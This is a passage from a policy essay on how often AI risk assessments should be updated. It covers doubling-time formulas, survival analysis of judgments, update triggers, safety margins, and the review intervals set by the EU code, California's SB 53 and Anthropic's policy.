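The formula assumes a constant doubling time. A publisher who used AISI's eight-month figure in December 2025 would have set an interval of 14 months for a judgment with k = 4. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that judgment would fail 7.4 months after publication, and readers would rely on it for another six and a half months before the next update. Even 4.7 months may be too long, because the leading models' progress between September 2025 and mid-2026 implies a doubling time of just over three months, which would shorten the interval for k = 4 to about four months.

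Progress also comes in jumps. METR's estimate for the leading model on software tasks rose from about five hours to about 12 in nine weeks, a factor of 2.4, so a single test result can be enough to invalidate a judgment with k = 2. The formula describes the average pace, so some judgments will fail well before their calculated date. A cautious publisher would therefore use the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports and update before the resulting interval ends.

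A less obvious assumption is that the evidence is up to date at the cut-off. This is nearly true for an institute that tests new models itself, but not for an assessment that summarises published research. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints). Iacono picked the studies by hand, so the figures may not hold for the whole field.

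Faster peer review would solve only part of this. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) analysed 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. By 2026, 97% of the publications evaluating a model with an identifiable successor came out after that successor. Among the journal articles published after a successor, about 81% reached the journal when the successor was already out. Much of the delay therefore comes from choosing a model, running the study and writing it up.

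An assessor can allow for this by subtracting the age of the evidence, A, as well:

T ≤ d × log₂(k) − L − A

With k = 4 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, evidence as old as Iacono's typical preprint would shorten the interval from 7.4 months to 5.6. Evidence 281 days old would leave no interval, because the judgment would expire within about a week of the cut-off.

This creates a conflict between recent evidence and strong evidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) describes the problem in medicine, where the most rigorous studies may concern models that clinicians no longer use. Better methods within a single study can't fix that. The 2025 laboratory trial of AI and biology has the same weakness, but an assessor who ignored it would have only quicker tests that don't measure what people can do in a laboratory.

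Finally, the formula needs a measurable threshold. Nobody can calculate k for a judgment that agents "struggle" with most tasks, and there is no agreed doubling time for how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. For such judgments, a publisher would have to look at how long similar ones have lasted.

### Measuring how long judgments last

Medical researchers have done this with survival analysis, a method first used to study how long patients live. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each review combined randomised or similar trials of a particular drug, device or procedure. They looked for the first sign that each one needed updating.

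They decided in advance to count two kinds of sign that a review needed updating. One was a numerical change, in which a main result gained or lost statistical significance or the size of an effect changed by at least 50%. The other was a change that would matter to a doctor, such as new information about harm. They found at least one sign for 57 of the reviews, and the median time before it appeared was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6).

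Many reviews went out of date well before the median time. Signs that an update was needed had appeared for 7% of reviews by the day of publication and for 23% within two years of it. The share also depends on the starting point, because reviews age between the last search for evidence and publication. Only 4% needed updating within a year of that search, compared with 15% within a year of publication.

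*Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 medical reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication, about four times the production delay of the International AI Safety Report. This delay is tolerable in medicine because conclusions there last for years. Even in fields with a very high rate of publication, conclusions survive for a median of just under three years, according to an estimate cited in *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

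AI would very easily meet a threshold of 50% change. If a time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by half in less than three months. The comparison is loose, since the size of a drug's effect and the length of a task are different kinds of quantity, but it shows why medical intervals can't simply be applied to AI.

Researchers could run the same kind of study on AI assessments. They would list every checkable judgment in a set of old assessments, including the dull ones, and define for each what result would contradict it. They would then record the time from the evidence cut-off to the first such result. Judgments that still hold when the study ends also count, because leaving them out would make the typical lifetime look too short. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

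S(t) = product of (1 − fᵢ / nᵢ) over every failure time up to t

S(t) is the share of judgments still holding at time t, fᵢ is the number that fail at a given time, and nᵢ is the number still holding just before it.

Four of the UK government's 2023 judgments illustrate this. The statement that studies didn't control for web search stopped being true after about three months. The phrase "some ability" to troubleshoot experiments became a serious understatement after about nine months, and the claim that agents fail most two-hour software tasks held for about 21. The judgment on self-replication still held after 26 months. The estimated share of judgments that still hold is therefore 75% after three months, 50% after nine and 25% after 21, which gives a median lifetime of nine months.

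If a reviewer doesn't count an understatement as a failure, because the sentence is still true, the median more than doubles, to 21 months. Four hand-picked judgments can't support a general estimate under either definition, and a proper study would need hundreds.

An update interval equal to the median lifetime would be too long, because half of the judgments would have failed by then. Shojania and colleagues found that 11% of reviews showed a sign of needing an update within two years of the last search, so a medical publisher who could accept one outdated review in ten would update after a little less than two years. If AI judgments fail at a constant rate with a median lifetime of 21 months, one in ten would have failed after 3.2 months. With a production delay of two months, that is only about five weeks after publication.

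The 2007 study also found that cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews. A study of AI assessments could similarly compare how quickly judgments about cyber security and about institutions go out of date, which would help publishers decide which chapters to revise more often. Such a study should also involve specialists in each subject, because Shojania and colleagues named their lack of specialists as a limitation.

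### Update triggers

A sudden jump can happen between scheduled updates, so a baseline also needs a list of events that trigger an update. The most detailed triggers in current use are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code writes a Model Report for each of its most advanced models, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs.

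Governments could do the same for each judgment. For example, they could write that a judgment about agents lapses once an agent completes half of a named set of two-hour tasks.

**A markedly stronger model** is the most obvious trigger for an update, but "markedly" should be defined with a number. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and it decides what counts as significant. A government could use a stricter rule, such as a result at least twice the published figure on the same test with the same settings.

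Results, rather than product launches, should trigger an update, because a new checkpoint or a larger token budget can also raise measured capability. The EU code lists further training, access to more tools and increased computing power during use among the reasons to update a Model Report.

**A saturated test** should trigger a change even if no one has a better figure yet. Once Claude Mythos Preview had saturated AISI's longest tasks, its measured time horizon was little more than a lower limit. An assessor could promise to add "at least" to a figure once any model passes 90% of the hardest tasks, and to name the test that will replace the saturated one.

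**A new uplift trial** needs a size threshold, or every small study would set off a revision. Shojania (2007), a survival analysis, defined a pivotal trial as one with at least three times as many participants as the previous largest, or one published in any of five leading medical journals. The biggest laboratory trial of AI and biology had 153 participants, so the next would need at least 459 to meet the size rule. Size alone is too narrow a test, because a smaller trial could change the judgment more if it tested trained biologists instead of beginners. The journal rule suits AI even less, since important results usually appear elsewhere first.

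**An incident** calls for a response in two stages. The EU code gives developers two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cyber security breach. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An assessor could likewise set one deadline for adding a warning beside the affected judgments and another for rewriting them. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counted as resolved when it ended, a 60-day limit would have expired on 11 September, ten days before the UN panel published its brief.

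Triggers only work if someone is watching for them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter complained that at the EU's AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Its staff were capable but constantly had urgent deadlines, so the experts recommended a separate foresight unit.

Such a unit wouldn't need to repeat every test for every model. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases that are most likely to change a conclusion, and running only these on a new model. If the answers changed, a full review would follow. This is sensible and takes little work, but nobody knows yet how well such small samples predict the result of a full rerun. Only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit clearly reran any of their tests on a successor model.

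### Safety margins

Assessors can also make their judgments last longer by considering models somewhat better than the ones they tested. The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

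The smallest useful margin for capability gains follows from the update interval:

m = 2^((T + L) / d)

With a six-month interval, a two-month production delay and a doubling time of 4.7 months, m is about 3.3. If the best models can reliably do two-hour tasks, the assessor should ask whether the conclusion would still hold for a model that could do six-and-a-half-hour tasks. If it would, the judgment should last until the next edition. If not, the assessor can revise sooner, or tell readers now what task length would change the conclusion.

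The margin for incomplete testing can be larger than the margin for future progress. When AISI raised its token limit twentyfold, this lengthened the same models' measured horizon sevenfold. Combining that with the 3.3-fold margin for future progress gives a factor of about 23, which would turn a two-hour horizon into more than a working week. That may be right for judging hostile states, but it would greatly exaggerate what a criminal with little money could do.

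Wide margins make assessments less informative. An assessor who multiplied every result by 23 could hardly rule out any risk, and a minister could not tell urgent warnings from routine ones. Assessors should therefore publish the measured figure and the margin separately, so readers can see how much of a warning comes from evidence and how much from caution. The EU code is also right to mention past accuracy. A survival analysis of old judgments would give assessors a basis for choosing margins, which they now have to guess.

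Anthropic's policy applies the same idea to the pace of research. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes "or expects" progress at double the normal rate, provided that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The company can therefore act before it has the measurements, though outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a test result.

### Intervals in law and company policy

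Several rules already set review intervals for AI developers. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

| Rule | Document | Longest normal interval | What prompts an earlier update |
|---|---|---|---|
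| EU code | Model Report, for a developer's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | Good reason to think the safety case no longer holds |
| EU code | Developer's safety framework | 12 months between reviews | A serious incident or another reason to doubt the framework |
| California's SB 53 | Developer's safety framework | 1 year between reviews | None specified; developers set their own criteria |
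| California's SB 53 | Report on a new model | None | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Updates "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | A separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |

Some of these intervals are flexible. Under the EU code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. California's three months is a default, and a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries.

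Anthropic also limits the production delay by requiring each Risk Report to cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. With that delay included and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a report issued every six months would have to allow for growth of about 2.8 times, and one issued every three months for about 1.8 times. The policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment but requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

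A government shouldn't copy these intervals without adjustment. Most of the documents cover one company's models, and a released model changes only when someone retrains it or gives it better tools. A baseline, however, describes the best AI available from anyone, so any developer's progress can make it out of date. If a developer has to reconsider its own model every six months, a government would find it hard to justify leaving its figures for the whole field unchanged for a year.

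These rules mostly bind companies, but one applies to California itself. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and advise whether terms such as "frontier model" still fit the technology. The department can't change the definitions, but its first report will at least show lawmakers whether they are out of date.

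### The case for revising less often

People rely on a baseline partly because it stays the same. A company needs to know which risks a regulator will ask about before it spends months training a model. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, to make the rules more predictable. They would allow emergency changes with immediate effect "only in very rare and exceptional cases". California's law similarly asks the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will apply to them.

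Anthropic's policy shows how much work it can take to keep up with a document that changes often. The company replaced the first version after almost 13 months, but it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A regulator who had cited the February version would have been four versions behind by 8 July. Anthropic publishes a record of the changes, so the regulator could catch up, but someone would have to read each version and decide whether the differences mattered.

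Many updates also change little. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that only 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews led to different results and conclusions. It warns that frequent updates may waste resources and that Cochrane's two-year policy might not suit every review. AI capabilities change much faster than most medical evidence, but a chapter on companies' incentives could easily go through several revisions without a new conclusion.

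Measurement error is another reason to be cautious about changing a baseline's judgments. If a regulator tied a legal duty to each new estimate of a time horizon, the duty might come and go without any real change in AI. Whoever maintains the baseline could publish new results at once but change a judgment only if the low end of the estimate's range supports the change, or if a second test gives a similar result. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 would have met the first condition, since the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was more than double the figure for GPT-5 in the 2026 edition of the international report.

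The work involved also limits how often full editions can be published. Bengio and colleagues needed a year from the start of planning to publish the 2026 edition. If full editions came out every six months, work on them would overlap, and the same reviewers would be commenting on one while the writers planned the next. Governments are also short of specialists. The EU chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they warned that ordinary government recruitment would lose the best candidates to places like the UK's institute, which pays more and hires faster.

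These are good arguments against reissuing everything every few months, but they don't justify leaving a wrong figure in place. A company gains nothing from a stable estimate of what AI can do if the estimate is false. It needs stability in the definitions, the list of risks and the levels at which its duties change, and a publisher can keep those fixed while updating the measurements.

Checking also takes much less work than revising. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that checked 24 medical reviews for new evidence between June 2011 and November 2012 and gave each a priority for updating. An AI assessor could use the same approach each month to rank judgments by how urgently they need updating.

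### A baseline with several intervals

A publisher could combine these ideas in one document and update its parts on different schedules. The intervals below are suggestions. Only the first comes directly from the formula, because the other parts have no reliable doubling time.

| Part of the baseline | Revise at least | Revise early after | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capabilities, such as time horizons | Every 3 months | A result at least double the published figure, or a saturated test | A few testing specialists |
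| Safeguards | Every 6 months | A new method that defeats several leading systems | Security specialists |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Every 12 months | A pivotal trial, or the first large trial with trained biologists | Biologists and security officials |
| Disputed judgments, such as loss of control | Every 12 months | A serious incident | The full international panel |
| Definitions, probability scales and legal thresholds | Every 2 years | Evidence that a definition no longer works | The full panel, after public consultation |

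The capability figures could keep to a three-month update schedule if specialists published them within one month of the cut-off. Each set would then be at most four months old when the next replaced it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would grow by about 1.8 times in four months, so judgments that survive one doubling would usually last until the next revision. With a doubling time of three months, they would fail about a month before that revision, and the trigger is meant to cover this case.

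The chapter on biological and chemical weapons has a longer, annual interval because a laboratory trial can take more than a year to organise. Revisions every three months would rely mostly on quick tests, whose connection to real laboratory work is uncertain. The assessor could add new test scores to the capability section and leave the judgment about uplift unchanged until there is better evidence.

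Each judgment should state its evidence cut-off and next review date. Iacono recommends writing that a particular model achieved a result on a particular date with a particular setup, rather than that "LLMs" achieve it. The research that assessors draw on often lacks these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that only 18.4% of full papers stated when the researchers had tested the models. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An assessor who repeats such a conclusion without the test date presents an old result as current.

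The main disadvantage of this design is that its parts may disagree. A capability figure published in March might undermine a judgment about loss of control that the international panel won't discuss until autumn. The specialists shouldn't rewrite the panel's judgment, but they could mark it "under review" and link to the new figure. Readers would then know about the conflict months before the panel resolved it.

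### Using an assessment that has lapsed

A judgment lapses when its review date passes without a revision, or when one of its triggers occurs and nobody responds. Most existing assessments have neither review dates nor triggers, so readers have to estimate whether a judgment has lapsed. They can start from the date of the underlying test, which may be much earlier than the date on the cover.

For example, the 25-minute figure for software tasks in the 2026 edition of the international report matches a test result from August 2025, which was 16 months old by December 2026. If the figure doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it would have grown to about two hours by then. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated for recent models, it would have grown to about six hours. Either is a better working assumption than 25 minutes, but a reader should use the range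 only to decide how urgently to look for newer results, and shouldn't quote it as a finding.

A lapsed judgment can still be useful, depending on what it claims. Readers can normally treat a finding that AI can do something as a minimum. They should treat a lapsed finding that AI can't do something as an open question, since the lapse doesn't show that AI now can, and sometimes the old evidence is still the best there is, as with the 2025 laboratory trial. Definitions and descriptions of how a type of attack works may be usable for years after the accompanying figures are out of date.

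How current an assessment needs to be also depends on the decision it informs. An old assessment may be good enough for planning a training course or choosing which risks to discuss at a meeting, but not for a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as dropping a safeguard because an assessment from two years ago found little risk. Old warnings need checking too, since better defences may have reduced the danger, but keeping a precaution for a few more weeks during the check will usually do less harm than removing one too early.

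Regulators can plan for a lapse in updates when they write their rules. A rule that refers to a baseline could name the version and set a date after which companies may no longer cite that version's reassuring judgments as evidence of safety. After that date, a company would have to provide recent test results for its own models until the government published a new version. The duty to protect the public would stay in force, so a late update wouldn't leave a gap in the law.
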